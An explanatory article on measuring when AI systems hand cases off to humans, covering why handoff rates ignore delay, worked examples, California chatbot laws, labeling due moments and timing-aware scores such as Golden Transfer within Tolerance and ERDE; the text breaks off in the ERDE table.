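# Measuring when AI systems hand off to humans

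## Why a handoff rate does not show whether help came in time

A handoff, which many engineers and researchers call "escalation", takes place when an AI system passes a case or conversation to a human. Companies build handoffs into chatbots, medical triage tools and AI agents that do office work, because these systems receive cases they cannot settle or should not settle alone. A handoff can come too early, on time, too late or never, and a count of handoffs alone does not show which of these happened.

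OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a handoff from a chatbot. An adult user can nominate a friend or relative as a contact. If monitoring software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that the company may notify this contact. Trained reviewers then look at the case, and if they share the concern, the contact receives a short message. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour, but that target covers only the review and doesn't limit how long a conversation may run before the software flags it.

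ChatGPT also points users in distress to helplines. This is a referral, a weak form of handoff in which the system tells the user to seek a human but transfers nothing. Some evaluators don't count referrals as handoffs. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a test of whether a customer-service reply connected the user with a human agent. A live transfer or a support ticket that a specialist will handle passes the test, but a phone number that the user must call fails it.

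In office work, the handoff often starts with a deferral, in which the system leaves the decision to a human or waits for more evidence. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for mixed teams of people and AI agents, lets an agent defer to a human when it has low confidence and conflicting evidence. The agent declares that it abstains and gives a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a limit on its authority. Coordinating software then opens the case for the right person.

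Triage tools use symptoms to rate how urgently a patient needs care. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means rating it as more urgent. Both are errors of degree, but under-triage usually also delays the patient's care.

The unit of timing here is the turn, which is one user message and the system's reply. The reference point is the due moment, which is the turn or time at which a handoff should have happened according to a stated standard. Delay is the handoff time minus the due moment, so it is negative when the handoff came early.

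### Precision and recall

Evaluators usually score handoffs with two measures from the study of classifiers. One is precision, the share of handoffs that were needed. A system with low precision wastes the time of the people who receive its cases.

Recall is the share of cases needing a handoff that got one. A system with low recall leaves people without the help they need. Recall trades off against precision, the share of handoffs that were needed, since a system that hands off every case has perfect recall but poor precision.

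Both come from the same small table of counts. Each conversation goes into one of four cells according to two yes-or-no facts: whether it needed a handoff and whether it got one. Write TP for the conversations that needed a handoff and got it, FP for those that got one without needing it, and FN for those that needed one and did not get it. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP)  and  recall = TP / (TP + FN).

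Neither formula includes the turn number. An evaluator could move every handoff in a test to the last turn of its conversation, and both results would stay the same. This is also true of any other score computed from the four counts, including accuracy and the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

### Ten conversations, two systems

In this example, two systems, A and B, handle the same ten conversations, each at most 12 turns long. Six of the conversations, C1 to C6, need a handoff, and the other four do not.

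| Conversation | Due at turn | A hands off at | Delay of A | B hands off at | Delay of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 9 | +6 |
| C2 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 11 | +7 |
| C3 | 5 | 4 | −1 | 10 | +5 |
| C4 | 6 | 7 | +1 | 12 | +6 |
| C5 | 8 | never (ends at 12) | none | never (ends at 12) | none |
| C6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 | +6 |
| C7 | not needed | 4 | none | 4 | none |
| C8 to C10 | not needed | never | none | never | none |

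Both systems hand off six of the ten conversations. Each hands off five of the six that needed a human, missing only C5, and one of the four that did not, C7. Both therefore have a recall of 5 out of 6, a precision of 5 out of 6 and an accuracy of 8 out of 10. But the median delay over the five needed handoffs is 0 turns for System A and 6 turns for System B. In C6, the user of System B needed a person at turn 2 and went through six more turns with the software before getting one.

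The table includes each kind of error that a timing measure has to distinguish. C5 is a missed handoff, because one was due and none happened before the conversation ended. C7 is an unneeded handoff. System A's handoff in C3 is premature, because the case did need a human but the system handed it off one turn before it was due. Precision and recall count both that premature handoff and System B's seven-turn delay in C2 as successes.

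Averaging the delays is also not enough, because a conversation with no handoff has no delay to average. The medians above therefore leave out C5, the case in which each system did worst. If observation stops before the event happens, say because a test cuts every conversation off at turn 12, statisticians call the event's time censored, meaning that they know only a lower bound on it. If something else ends the case first and rules out a handoff, such as the user giving up and leaving, they call it a competing event. They also describe timing turn by turn with the hazard, which is the chance that the event happens at this turn given that it has not happened yet. System A hands off one of the six needy conversations at turn 2, so the hazard there is 1 in 6. It hands off one of the remaining five at turn 3, so the hazard there is 1 in 5.

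### How common measures would score the two systems

*SCOPE* uses the whole conversation to judge whether the case warranted a handoff, then checks whether the agent's final reply made one. The reply passes if the two answers match. If each conversation ended with its handoff, Systems A and B would both pass on the same eight conversations.

Commercial dashboards come a little closer to measuring timing. Microsoft's list of metrics for business agents defines escalation rate as the share of engaged sessions that the agent handed off, which would be 60 per cent for both A and B if every conversation counted as one engaged session. Microsoft's *Bot dashboard* adds an average escalation time, the mean number of minutes a customer spends with the bot before the transfer. Counted in turns instead of minutes, and with C7 included, the average is about 4.2 for System A and 9 for System B, so a manager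 would at least notice a difference.

But that average is measured from the start of the conversation. A handoff at turn 6 counts the same in C4, where turn 6 is the right time, as in C6, where it is four turns late. A service whose customers tend to reveal their real problem late will have a long average even if it never keeps anyone waiting.

This gap also affects how researchers read live trials. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports a trial in which some users of a conversational assistant got a redesigned version. The share of replies that routed a user to a human on request fell from 5.60 to 3.08 per cent, and the share that only offered a human fell from 9.56 to 2.49 per cent. Among the same users, the rate of actual handoffs barely changed, from 8.56 to 8.20 per cent, and the paper takes this as evidence that the new version was not holding back cases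 it should have passed on. The figures are fair evidence that about as many handoffs took place, but they would be the same if each handoff had come several turns later, which is the only way System B differs from System A.

A signed timing score is technically feasible. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) uses one for a related problem, deciding when an assistant should speak in a group chat. Its benchmark, PITCH, contains 35 conversations and 1,091 human judgements about timing. A model's score is its distance in turns from the nearest turn that someone marked as ideal, positive if late and negative if early. The benchmark keeps all the judgements rather than reducing them to one correct turn, because people in the same chat can reasonably disagree about when a remark would be welcome. Deciding when a handoff is due raises the same difficulty, and the stakes can be much higher.

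### Waiting against acting

A score that ignores timing also rewards late handoffs. Evidence about a case accumulates during the conversation, so a system judged only on precision and recall does best by waiting until shortly before the end, when the most evidence is available. The risk that the user will leave first limits this delay.

Some waiting is still sensible. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) sets out the basic economics for an agent that makes one decision at a time. Such an agent spreads its errors at scale if it never escalates and saves nobody any work if it always does. Suppose a human review costs *c*, a wrong decision by the agent costs a larger amount *w*, and the agent is right with probability *p*. Acting alone then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*w* and escalating costs *c*, so the agent should escalate when *p* is below 1 − *c*/*w*. If an error costs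 four times as much as a review, this threshold is 75 per cent.

The eight language models tested, mostly small or older ones, behaved as if they had very different thresholds for escalating. GPT-5-mini tended to go ahead on its own unless its accuracy fell below about 53 per cent, whereas GPT-5-nano, from the same family, escalated more often than not until its accuracy reached about 91 per cent. In every test, though, the agent saw the complete case, made a prediction and then chose once between acting and escalating. The tests were not timed, and the agent could not ask another question before choosing.

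At every turn of a conversation, the system can ask another question instead of handing off. Suppose 100 people tell a triage chatbot that their chest feels tight, and 20 of them need a human. Handing off all 100 at once means 80 unneeded handoffs. If one more question would safely show that 60 of those 80 don't need a human, asking it prevents 60 unneeded handoffs but makes the 20 people in need wait another turn. The question is worth asking only if the harm to each person who waits is less than the harm of three unneeded handoffs. If a further question would clear only 10 of the remaining 20, it delays the same 20 people, and the harm it can justify drops to half an unneeded handoff each. Each question typically prevents fewer unneeded handoffs than the one before, while the harm of waiting may stay the same or grow. The system can ask a dozen questions about a disputed refund, but in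 a heart attack even the second may do more harm than good.

The right moment therefore depends on how fast the evidence improves and how fast the harm grows, and a handoff rate measures neither. When a user states suicidal thoughts outright, there is little more evidence to wait for. Nepal, Heo and colleagues found in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) that chatbots nearly always refer these users at once. Timing is harder when the signs are spread across several messages and no single message is conclusive.

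### A law that counts referrals

Legal duties can also leave out timing. California's companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notification that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline, "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm". The law does not specify how many turns or minutes may pass before the notification appears, though a court might well read "if" as requiring promptness.

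The reporting duty is even narrower. From July 1, 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many referral notifications they issued in the previous calendar year, and describe their protocols. The report may contain only the listed items, so an operator that logged its delays could not include them. The list also omits the number of users who expressed suicidal thoughts, which is needed to calculate even recall. If the handoffs in the ten conversations were crisis referrals, the operators of System A and System B would both report six.

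A law can specify when an operator must act. SB 243 requires that users known to be minors get a break reminder at least every three hours. A second statute, Adam's Law, replaces SB 243's provisions on minors and will impose most of its new duties from July 1, 2027, as the lawyers Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026). Its enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, calls for "timely" support with a crisis referral for child users. If the operator determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat of self-harm or suicide, it must either give the child a direct route to a crisis line or notify a linked parent "as soon as practicable", as long as the notice does not put the child at risk.

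An earlier draft of the bill required notice to the parent within 12 hours of the child's account showing a substantial risk of harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a June hearing. The enacted version drops the 12-hour limit and counts from when the operator determines that there is a threat, rather than from when the account shows a risk. An operator that takes a week to notice the danger and then alerts the parent within minutes has acted as soon as practicable under the enacted version, but would have been almost a week late under the earlier draft.

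## Defining the handoff, the clock and the moment it was due

The draft and enacted versions of Adam's Law start the clock at different moments. An evaluator measuring delay must also decide when the clock starts, as well as what unit it runs in and which event stops it. Each decision can change the measured delay by several turns, about the difference between System A and System B.

### Which event counts as the handoff

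Help from a human usually comes in stages. A chatbot may mention that talking to someone could help, then name a resource such as a crisis line, then offer a transfer. The user may accept the offer, and a human replies some time later. In conversation C2, a handoff was due at turn 4 and System B made one at turn 11. Suppose the conversation went like this:

| Event in C2 | Turn | Delay in turns |
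|---|---|---|
| System B mentions that a person could help | 5 | +1 |
| It names a phone line | 7 | +3 |
| It offers a transfer | 9 | +5 |
| The user accepts and the transfer goes through | 11 | +7 |
| A human sends a first reply | 11, after 25 minutes in a queue | +7 |

If any mention of help counted as a handoff, System B would be just one turn late, but the mention and the phone line are only referrals. The turn count leaves out the 25 minutes in the queue because the user and the system exchange no messages then.

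Models often stop partway through this sequence. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations that clinicians wrote about suicide and self-harm. The researchers sampled 200 cases in which a model recognised the crisis but left out a step that the clinicians wanted, such as naming a specific crisis service. The model offered some route to human help in 94.5 per cent of these cases, but named a crisis line or emergency service in only 77 per cent. An evaluator who requires a named service would therefore count 35 fewer referrals in this sample than one who accepts any route to human help.

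In 21 per cent of the multi-turn conversations in that sample, the model gave a route to help in an earlier reply but left it out of the last one. Rein and colleagues grade only the last reply, reasoning that a step in an abandoned earlier reply does not help the user. A timing measure needs to record both the turn at which each event first happened and whether the offer still stood at the end. Otherwise, a chatbot that names a crisis line at turn 2 and then returns to ordinary conversation for twenty turns would get full marks for speed.

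Referrals also differ in quality. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) present MIRROR-Eval, which tests companion apps and general chatbots with simulated users in suicidal crisis. Its rubric has one code for giving out a crisis line or similar resource, which a chatbot can meet without asking about the danger. A separate code for urgent referral requires the chatbot to assess the user's safety and direct them to a specific service. A chatbot could therefore meet the first code by pasting a crisis line's number at turn 2 and not ask about the danger until turn 9.

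In customer service and office work, a long time can pass between offering a case and someone accepting it. If an evaluator counts a support ticket as a handoff, the clock stops when the agent files the ticket, even if a specialist doesn't open it until the next day. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* separates the offer from the acceptance. At the end of a shift, for example, a worker proposes a handoff with a summary of the tasks, their status and anything blocking them. The software reassigns the work only after a colleague accepts. The protocol also lets an agent ask a person a quick question and continue with a default answer if nobody replies within a set time. If an evaluator counted every such question as a handoff, the total would include cases in which no human took part.

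The safest course is to log the time of every event and state which event the headline figure uses. The accepted transfer is a sensible default, because a human is responsible for the case from then on. For a crisis service, the human's first reply is better, since a place in a queue does little to help a person in danger. A chatbot with no human staff can only make referrals, so its evaluators should report a referral delay.

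### Turns, minutes, days or share of the task

Turns are the easiest unit to count. In a simulated test they are often the only meaningful one, because a simulated user replies within seconds. They also work well for measuring harms that come from the replies themselves, since every extra turn is another chance for bad advice. But they are a poor guide to elapsed time. Ten turns can take two minutes if a frightened user types quickly, or a week if someone opens a companion app for a turn or two each evening.

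Even similar conversations differ widely in pace. The groups in *When Should AI Chime In?* chatted by text for 15 to 25 minutes and exchanged 16 to 227 messages. A delay of ten messages would last about a minute in the busiest chat and roughly 10 to 15 minutes in the slowest.

Minutes are the right unit when harm grows regardless of what anyone types, as when someone is having a heart attack or an agent is deleting the wrong files. Days suit problems that build up over many sessions. A live service can easily log a timestamp with every turn, so its evaluators can report both turns and elapsed time.

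For an agent on a long task, the share of the task done before the handoff may be more informative. A human who takes over a half-finished data migration has more to undo than one who takes over at the start. Shares also make short and long cases comparable. In the group chats, people placed an AI's message 49 per cent of the way through on average, while models that had to decide live placed it at 27 per cent.

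However, a share can be calculated only when the total is known. Most conversations have no planned length, and a handoff usually ends the part that the AI system handles. If the total covers only that part, System A's handoff at turn 3 of C1 comes 100 per cent of the way through. The unit works for fixed transcripts and for tasks with a known number of steps.

### Where the clock starts

In C2, System B handed off at turn 11, counting from the opening message, and 7 turns after the due moment. If System B also kept an internal risk score that first rose at turn 9, the delay measured from that rise would be only 2 turns.

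A clock that starts at the opening message also counts turns in which nothing was wrong, as the dashboards' averages do. Starting it when the handoff was due avoids this, but someone has to determine when that was. Starting it at the system's own first sign of concern requires no outside judgement. *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents* (Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2026) calls this interval the unease lead time.

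The simulated patients are on a surgical ward, with new readings every hour. Formulas turn the readings into three numbers between 0 and 1: stability *S*, urgency *U* and control margin *C*, which reflects how much reserve the patient has left. These combine into an "escalation pressure".

*E* = 0.4(1 − *S*) + 0.4*U* + 0.2(1 − *C*).

The agent escalates when *E* reaches 0.6. The unease lead time runs from the first hour in which *E* exceeds 0.3 until the escalation.

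For an agent with no memory of earlier hours, low blood pressure alone gives *S* = 0.7, *U* = 0.4 and *C* = 1, so *E* is 0.28 and the clock does not start. If the patient's blood oxygen also falls below 94 per cent, *E* rises to 0.52 and the clock starts. If rapid breathing follows, *E* rises to 0.68 and the agent escalates. If these signs appear in hours 1, 4 and 6 and persist, the unease lead time is two hours, although the patient began to get worse five hours before the escalation.

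In the tests, this memoryless agent had the longest average lead time, at 2.5 hours. An agent that smoothed its risk estimates over time averaged 2.0 hours, and one that also gave them momentum averaged 2.3. It is hard to say which is best, because a long lead time gives staff more warning if they can watch the pressure rise, but also means the agent hesitated for longer. Subaharan and colleagues present the measure as a way to capture anticipation, yet they read the memoryless agent's long lead time as a sign of delay. The figures are weak evidence of how language models hesitate, because the patients were synthetic and fixed formulas made every decision, while the language model only wrote the notes.

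A bigger problem is that a system that detects nothing until it hands off has a lead time of zero. Doctors face a similar problem when measuring how quickly they treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Researchers have started the clock when the patient arrives in hospital, when a reading such as blood pressure crosses a threshold, or at diagnosis. *Reducing mortality in severe sepsis*, a study of nearly 900 patients in Portugal, used arrival and warned that starting at diagnosis may give doctors "a false reassurance". If the clock starts at diagnosis, a doctor who takes six hours to recognise sepsis and then treats it at once looks prompt. Adam's Law has the same weakness because its clock starts at the operator's own determination.

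Unease lead time is still useful for finding out where a delay arose, because the delay splits into two parts:

delay = (first concern − due moment) + (handoff − first concern).

Of System B's seven turns in C2, five were spent noticing the problem and two acting on it. A developer would shorten the detection delay by improving detection, and the delay in acting by changing what the system does once its score rises. Good detection does not guarantee action. Rein and colleagues found that models left out at least one of the clinicians' resource steps in 35.3 per cent of the conversations where they had fully recognised the crisis.

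### Expert labels on each turn

A person or a rule has to determine the due moment. Most directly, experts can read the transcripts and mark the turn at which the case first needed a human. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*. They had a language model play patients, drawing on real accounts of mental health problems, and collected 662 conversations with two chatbot models. Five licensed psychologists judged each user turn in light of the preceding conversation, marking it as safe, a risk of self-harm or a risk of harm to others. The first turn marked as a risk can serve as the due moment.

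The psychologists agreed more about whether a conversation became risky than about when. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.79 for whole conversations and 0.60 for single turns. In 426 conversations, more than one psychologist saw a risk. The turns they chose as its start matched in 61.3 per cent of these conversations, differed by one turn in 13.4 per cent and differed by more in 25.4 per cent.

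Rein and colleagues had much less success. Three clinicians rated the safety of 492 chatbot replies, and their agreement was about 0.03 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure. The same clinicians reached 0.64 when they checked the final replies of the same conversations against specific criteria, so the researchers withdrew the turn-by-turn measure. Kappa can exaggerate disagreement when nearly all the labels are the same. On criteria about moralising, for instance, the clinicians gave matching verdicts 85.9 per cent of the time, but their kappa was only 0.21. Still, the wording of the question probably matters, because deciding whether a message shows a risk that calls for action is a narrower task than deciding how safe a reply is.

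How an evaluator merges the labels also changes the due moment. Areias and colleagues counted a turn as risky if at least one psychologist marked it. The due moment is then the earliest turn any of them chose, so an extra annotator can only move it earlier and make the system look slower. The researchers also tried a majority vote on whole conversations. Their detector's precision for harm to others fell from 0.84 to 0.55, because many conversations it had flagged no longer counted as risky. Its results for self-harm hardly changed.

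### Thresholds in a script or a rule

A test designer can instead write the moment a handoff is due into the script. MIRROR-Eval has a five-level scale of user risk: none, early signs, suicidal thought, suicidal planning and suicidal action. Each of its six simulated users has two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. An evaluator could declare a handoff due as soon as the user reaches a chosen level.

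This only works if experts accept the levels. Liao and colleagues asked six clinical and other specialists whether they agreed with each definition. At least five accepted every level except "early signs", which four accepted. Liao and colleagues attributed this to the unclear boundary between ordinary distress and the first warning of clinical risk, and revised the rubric in response to the feedback. With six raters, one changed vote moves the agreement rate by 17 percentage points, so the result is only suggestive. But disagreement about this level complicates timing, because a system that aims to act early has to act on early signs.

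The specialists also voted on definitions, but a language model, GPT-5.4, assigned the levels to the actual messages. People can agree on what "suicidal planning" means and still disagree about whether a particular message shows it.

A script also doesn't necessarily fix when the user reveals the danger. In MIRROR-Eval, a second language model improvises the user's side over 20 turns, and in one conversation a man with a plan first hinted at it at turn 8. A user might disclose a plan at turn 2 to a chatbot that asks direct questions, but at turn 15 or not at all to one that never asks. If the handoff is due when the user discloses the plan, the chatbot that never asks will appear to be on time.

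Rein and colleagues avoid this by fixing the user's messages in advance, so that every model faces the same ones. The simulated user therefore cannot respond to a good question. Before running the benchmark, they checked a sample to confirm that at least 90 per cent of the fixed messages still made sense after the models' new replies.

Even a detailed rule leaves room for disagreement. SEP-1 is the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services' measure of sepsis care in US hospitals. According to *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, its "time zero" for severe sepsis is when the patient meets the last of three criteria, all within six hours: a documented suspicion of infection, at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, and acute organ dysfunction. In *Variability in determining sepsis time zero and bundle compliance rates*, Rhee, Brown and colleagues found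 that three reviewers who applied the measure to 80 cases agreed on time zero in only 29.

### An acceptable window

Annotators can also mark a range of acceptable turns. Subaharan and colleagues, for example, classify escalations as early, late or within the acceptable hours. *When Should AI Chime In?* has the most detailed evidence on how people choose such a window, although it concerns ordinary group chats.

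The researchers recruited 89 people and put them in groups of two to four. Each group discussed a research topic or planned a trip or event. The participants then wrote 384 factual messages that an AI could usefully have added to their chat. For each message, the members of the group reread the transcript and separately marked an ideal turn and the earliest and latest acceptable turns, or said that the message should not appear at all. A turn was one person's message. Finally, the participants saw one another's choices and could revise their own.

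Everyone in the group chose the same ideal turn for only 30 per cent of the messages. The typical gap between the earliest and latest choice was two turns, but for about a tenth of the messages it was 19 or more. People agreed far more about windows of acceptable turns. For 77 per cent of the messages, at least one turn was acceptable to the whole group. One person's window was typically six or seven turns wide, and the part the whole group shared was typically three.

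Some of the disagreement arose because more than one moment was suitable. A snack suggestion, for example, fitted both when food first came up and when the group returned to the subject much later. Handoffs are unlikely to work like this, because a user who needs a human at turn 4 will usually still need one at turn 10, and more urgently. A handoff window therefore needs a fixed last turn, after which any handoff counts as late.

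Windows also make it easier to succeed by chance. In the group-chat study, a random turn matched somebody's ideal turn 3.7 per cent of the time but fell inside somebody's window 25.5 per cent of the time. An evaluator who uses windows should report how wide they are and how often a random choice would fall inside them.

### Live labels and hindsight

The participants marked their windows after the conversation had ended, but an AI system has to decide while it is still going on. To measure the effect of this difference, the researchers gave 15 models the same messages to place. When the models saw the whole transcript, they chose at least one participant's ideal turn 57.8 per cent of the time and a turn within at least one participant's window 92.7 per cent of the time. When they saw one turn at a time and had to decide at each whether to post the message, the figures fell to 19.0 and 50.5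 per cent. Showing them the next five turns as well raised the share of ideal turns only to 22.4 per cent.

Most of the models' live errors were early. The models posted before any participant's window had opened in 46.4 per cent of cases, and after every window had closed in 1.0 per cent. Lay people who did the same live task were early in 39.7 per cent of cases and matched an ideal turn in 23.7 per cent. Their advantage over the models deserves little weight because it is small and the paper gives the number of lay placements as 192 in one place and 331 in another.

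The models may post too early partly because they rarely consider waiting. When they decided to post, 92.8 per cent of their recorded justifications were about the message's relevance to the current turn, and only 0.14 per cent were about whether to wait. The design of the task probably contributes too. A decision to post is final, so a small risk of posting too soon builds up with each turn. If the risk is 5 per cent per turn, 40 per cent of messages will have been posted within ten turns.

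The gap between the two conditions shows how much knowing the rest of the conversation helps a judge, and the same applies to people who label handoffs. These results do not show that chatbots hand off too early, because the models already had a finished message to post and faced little penalty for posting it.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it. An annotator who knows that a user disclosed a suicide plan at turn 9 may find a warning in a weary remark at turn 2 and put the due moment there. A system that hands off at turn 9 then looks seven turns late, even if no careful reader would have called for a human at turn 2. Hindsight can also make labels later. In the group chats, participants who had the full transcript tended to choose later turns than lay people deciding live.

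### Carrying the disagreement into the scores

Any score that uses the moment a handoff was due depends on who labels that moment. Two reviewers judged the same 80 sepsis cases in the study by Rhee and colleagues, and one found that 11 per cent met the standard while the other found 23 per cent. Areias and colleagues built a detector that first raised the alarm at the labelled turn in 55.3 per cent of risky conversations. The psychologists who labelled the conversations agreed on the turn in only 61.3 per cent of those that several of them marked as risky. With labels this inconsistent, an evaluator cannot tell a system that is always right from one that is often off by one turn.

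More careful labelling can reduce the disagreement, and the evaluator can report what remains. A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. Give at least three annotators a written definition of when a handoff is due, and have them work independently. Keep their labels from before any discussion. In the group-chat study, a participant's ideal turn matched those of the others 31.3 per cent of the time at first and 40.6 per cent after they had seen one another's choices, and some of that rise may be conformity.
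2. Reveal each conversation one turn at a time and hide what follows. Mix in conversations that never need a handoff, so that the annotators do not learn to expect one.
3. At every turn, ask whether a handoff now would be too early, well timed or overdue. The well-timed turns form the annotator's window, and the first of them can serve as the due moment if a score needs a single turn.
4. Score every system separately under each annotator's labels and publish the range.

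The annotators need transcripts that continue past the handoff. Otherwise they cannot tell that System A's handoff at turn 4 of C3 was premature, because the AI's part of the conversation stopped before turn 5. Areias and colleagues created such continuations for their own comparison by running the rest of the conversation both with and without the safety system's guidance when their detector confirmed a risk.

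Suppose three annotators label the five conversations that both systems handed off correctly, and the due moments used so far are annotator 1's.

| Conversation | Due (annotator 1) | Due (annotator 2) | Due (annotator 3) | A hands off at | B hands off at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| C2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| C3 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| C4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| C6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
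| **Median delay of A** | 0 | +1 | −1 | | |
| **Median delay of B** | +6 | +7 | +5 | | |

System B's median delay is six turns longer than System A's whichever annotator is right. The number of premature handoffs is much less certain. System A made one according to annotator 1, none according to annotator 2 and three according to annotator 3. If the window in each conversation runs from the earliest to the latest of the three due moments, System A hands off inside it in all five conversations, while System B hands off four to six turns outside it each time. An evaluator could safely publish the ranking of the two systems, but not a count of System A's premature handoffs.

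## Scoring early, late and missed handoffs

Once an evaluator has a due moment for each conversation, the simplest report is a count of early, on-time, late and missed handoffs. The table below uses annotator 1's due moments, and a handoff is on time only if it came at exactly the due turn.

| Outcome | Counted out of | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | the 6 that needed a handoff | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) |
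| Premature | the 6 that needed a handoff | 1 (17%) | 0 (0%) |
| On time | the 6 that needed a handoff | 2 (33%) | 0 (0%) |
| Late | the 6 that needed a handoff | 2 (33%) | 5 (83%) |
| Unneeded | the 4 that did not need one | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) |

Every conversation that needed a human has a missed, premature, on-time or late handoff, so the four rates add up to 100 per cent. Evaluators should publish all four, because a developer could lower the late rate by making the system give up on slow cases instead of handing them off, and this would show up only as a higher missed rate.

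The unneeded handoff rate in the table divides unneeded handoffs by the number of conversations that didn't need a human, since only those conversations can produce one. This rate doesn't change with the mix of cases, whereas dividing by all handoffs gives a figure that does (1 in 6 here, or 1 minus precision). But the rate in the table can make the workload look small. If only 10 of 1,000 conversations need a human, an unneeded rate of 25 per cent means about 250 unneeded handoffs.

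None of these rates distinguishes a handoff one turn late from one seven turns late, so the report also needs to give the delays. With hundreds of conversations, a running total is easier to read than a list. System A had handed off three of the six conversations that needed a handoff by the due moment, and five by one turn later. System B had handed off none by four turns after the due moment, one by five, four by six and five by seven. The running total keeps C5 in the denominator, whereas a median delay leaves it out.

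Researchers who rank dozens of systems, or train one, usually want a single score. One such score comes from customer service, and two come from research on detecting mental illness early.

### Golden Transfer within Tolerance

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Time to Transfer*, designed a score for chatbots that pass shoppers to human agents. They objected that F1 treats a near miss as a complete failure. If a handoff was due at the sixth message and the system made it at the fifth, F1 is 0. Their score, Golden Transfer within Tolerance, gives partial credit that shrinks as the handoff moves away from the due moment. For a conversation with one due moment and one handoff, it is

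score = exp( −Δ² / (2*T*²(1 − *λ* sgn Δ)) ).

Here Δ is the delay, and *T* is the tolerance, which Liu and colleagues set to 1, 2 or 3 messages. The term sgn Δ is +1 for a late handoff, −1 for an early one and 0 for one exactly on time. The weight *λ* lies between −1 and 1. A positive *λ* penalises late handoffs more heavily, which protects the customer, and a negative *λ* penalises early ones more heavily, which protects the agents' time. A conversation scores 1 if it needed no handoff and got none, and 0 if it got an unneeded handoff or the system missed a needed one.

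With *T* = 3 and *λ* = 0, the formula reduces to exp(−Δ²/18). A handoff one turn late then scores 0.946, and one six turns late scores 0.135. A handoff three turns late still scores 0.607, so the tolerance is not a cut-off. Raising *λ* to 0.5 lowers the score for being one turn late to 0.895 and raises the score for being one turn early to 0.964.

System A scores an average of 0.784 over the ten conversations, and System B scores 0.372. The score is fairly stable when the labels move by a turn or two. Depending on the annotator, System A has one, zero or three premature handoffs, but its score is 0.784, 0.764 or 0.769.

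To test the score, Liu and colleagues collected two sets of Chinese customer-service dialogues from the shopping site Taobao, 3,500 about clothing and 4,000 about makeup. The dialogues averaged about ten messages, counting both the customer's and the chatbot's. An expert marked each message as "normal" or "transferable", and a second expert checked at least half of the dialogues. A message was transferable if the customer asked for a human, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative emotions, and sometimes if it repeated an earlier message. More than nine in ten dialogues had at least one transferable message.

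The results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small neural networks that labelled messages and did not hold conversations. Liu and colleagues' model, DAMI, had an F1 score of 67.2 per cent on the clothing data, against 61.8 for the best earlier model. With a tolerance of three messages, the scores were 85.5 and 81.1 per cent. The choice of *λ* had a larger effect than these averages show. It could change which model scored higher, so a team that chose *λ* after seeing the results could influence the ranking. On the makeup data with *T* = 2, one older model beat another when *λ* was −0.5 or lower and lost to it when *λ* was −0.25 or higher.

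The score has a more serious weakness when a dialogue has several transferable messages, as these dialogues did on average. It matches each message the system flags to the nearest labelled one, then averages over the flagged messages. It therefore doesn't penalise the system for labelled messages it never flagged, as long as the system flagged at least one message.

One of the paper's examples shows the effect. A shopper asks how to get a promotional price, and at message 7 the chatbot replies with a long, unhelpful text. At message 9 the shopper doesn't understand how to place an order, and at message 12 the shopper asks whether any human is there. The experts marked all three messages as transferable. A system that flags only message 12 gets a perfect score of 1 because it matched a label exactly, even though a handoff was due five messages earlier. If the score were measured from message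 7, it would be 0.249.

In this dialogue, DAMI flagged messages 7, 9, 10 and 12, and an older model in the same test flagged only 10 and 12. With *T* = 3, DAMI scores only slightly higher, at 0.986 against 0.973, although it would have brought in a human three messages sooner. If only the first flag is compared with the first label, DAMI scores 1 and the older model 0.607. This comparison is better for handoffs because the first transfer normally ends the chatbot's part of the conversation.

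### Early Risk Detection Error

Researchers in early detection have been scoring delay for longer. *eRisk*, hosted by the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum (CLEF), is a yearly set of shared tasks on detecting risks such as depression from what people write online. In the best-known format, a system receives each Reddit user's writing one post at a time and decides after every post whether to raise an alert. An alert is final, much like a handoff, but a system that waits can still raise one after a later post.

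Losada and Crestani introduced the Early Risk Detection Error (ERDE) for this purpose in 2016. *Detecting Early Onset of Depression from Social Media Text* (Bucur and Dinu, 2020) sets out the four possible penalties for each user. ERDE is the average penalty over all users, so lower is better.

| Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|
| At risk, alert after *k* posts | *c*_tp × (1 − 1/(1 + e^(*k* − *o*))) |
| At risk, no alert | *c*_fn = 1 |
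| Not at risk, alert | *c*_fp = 0.1296 |
| Not at risk, no alert | 0 |

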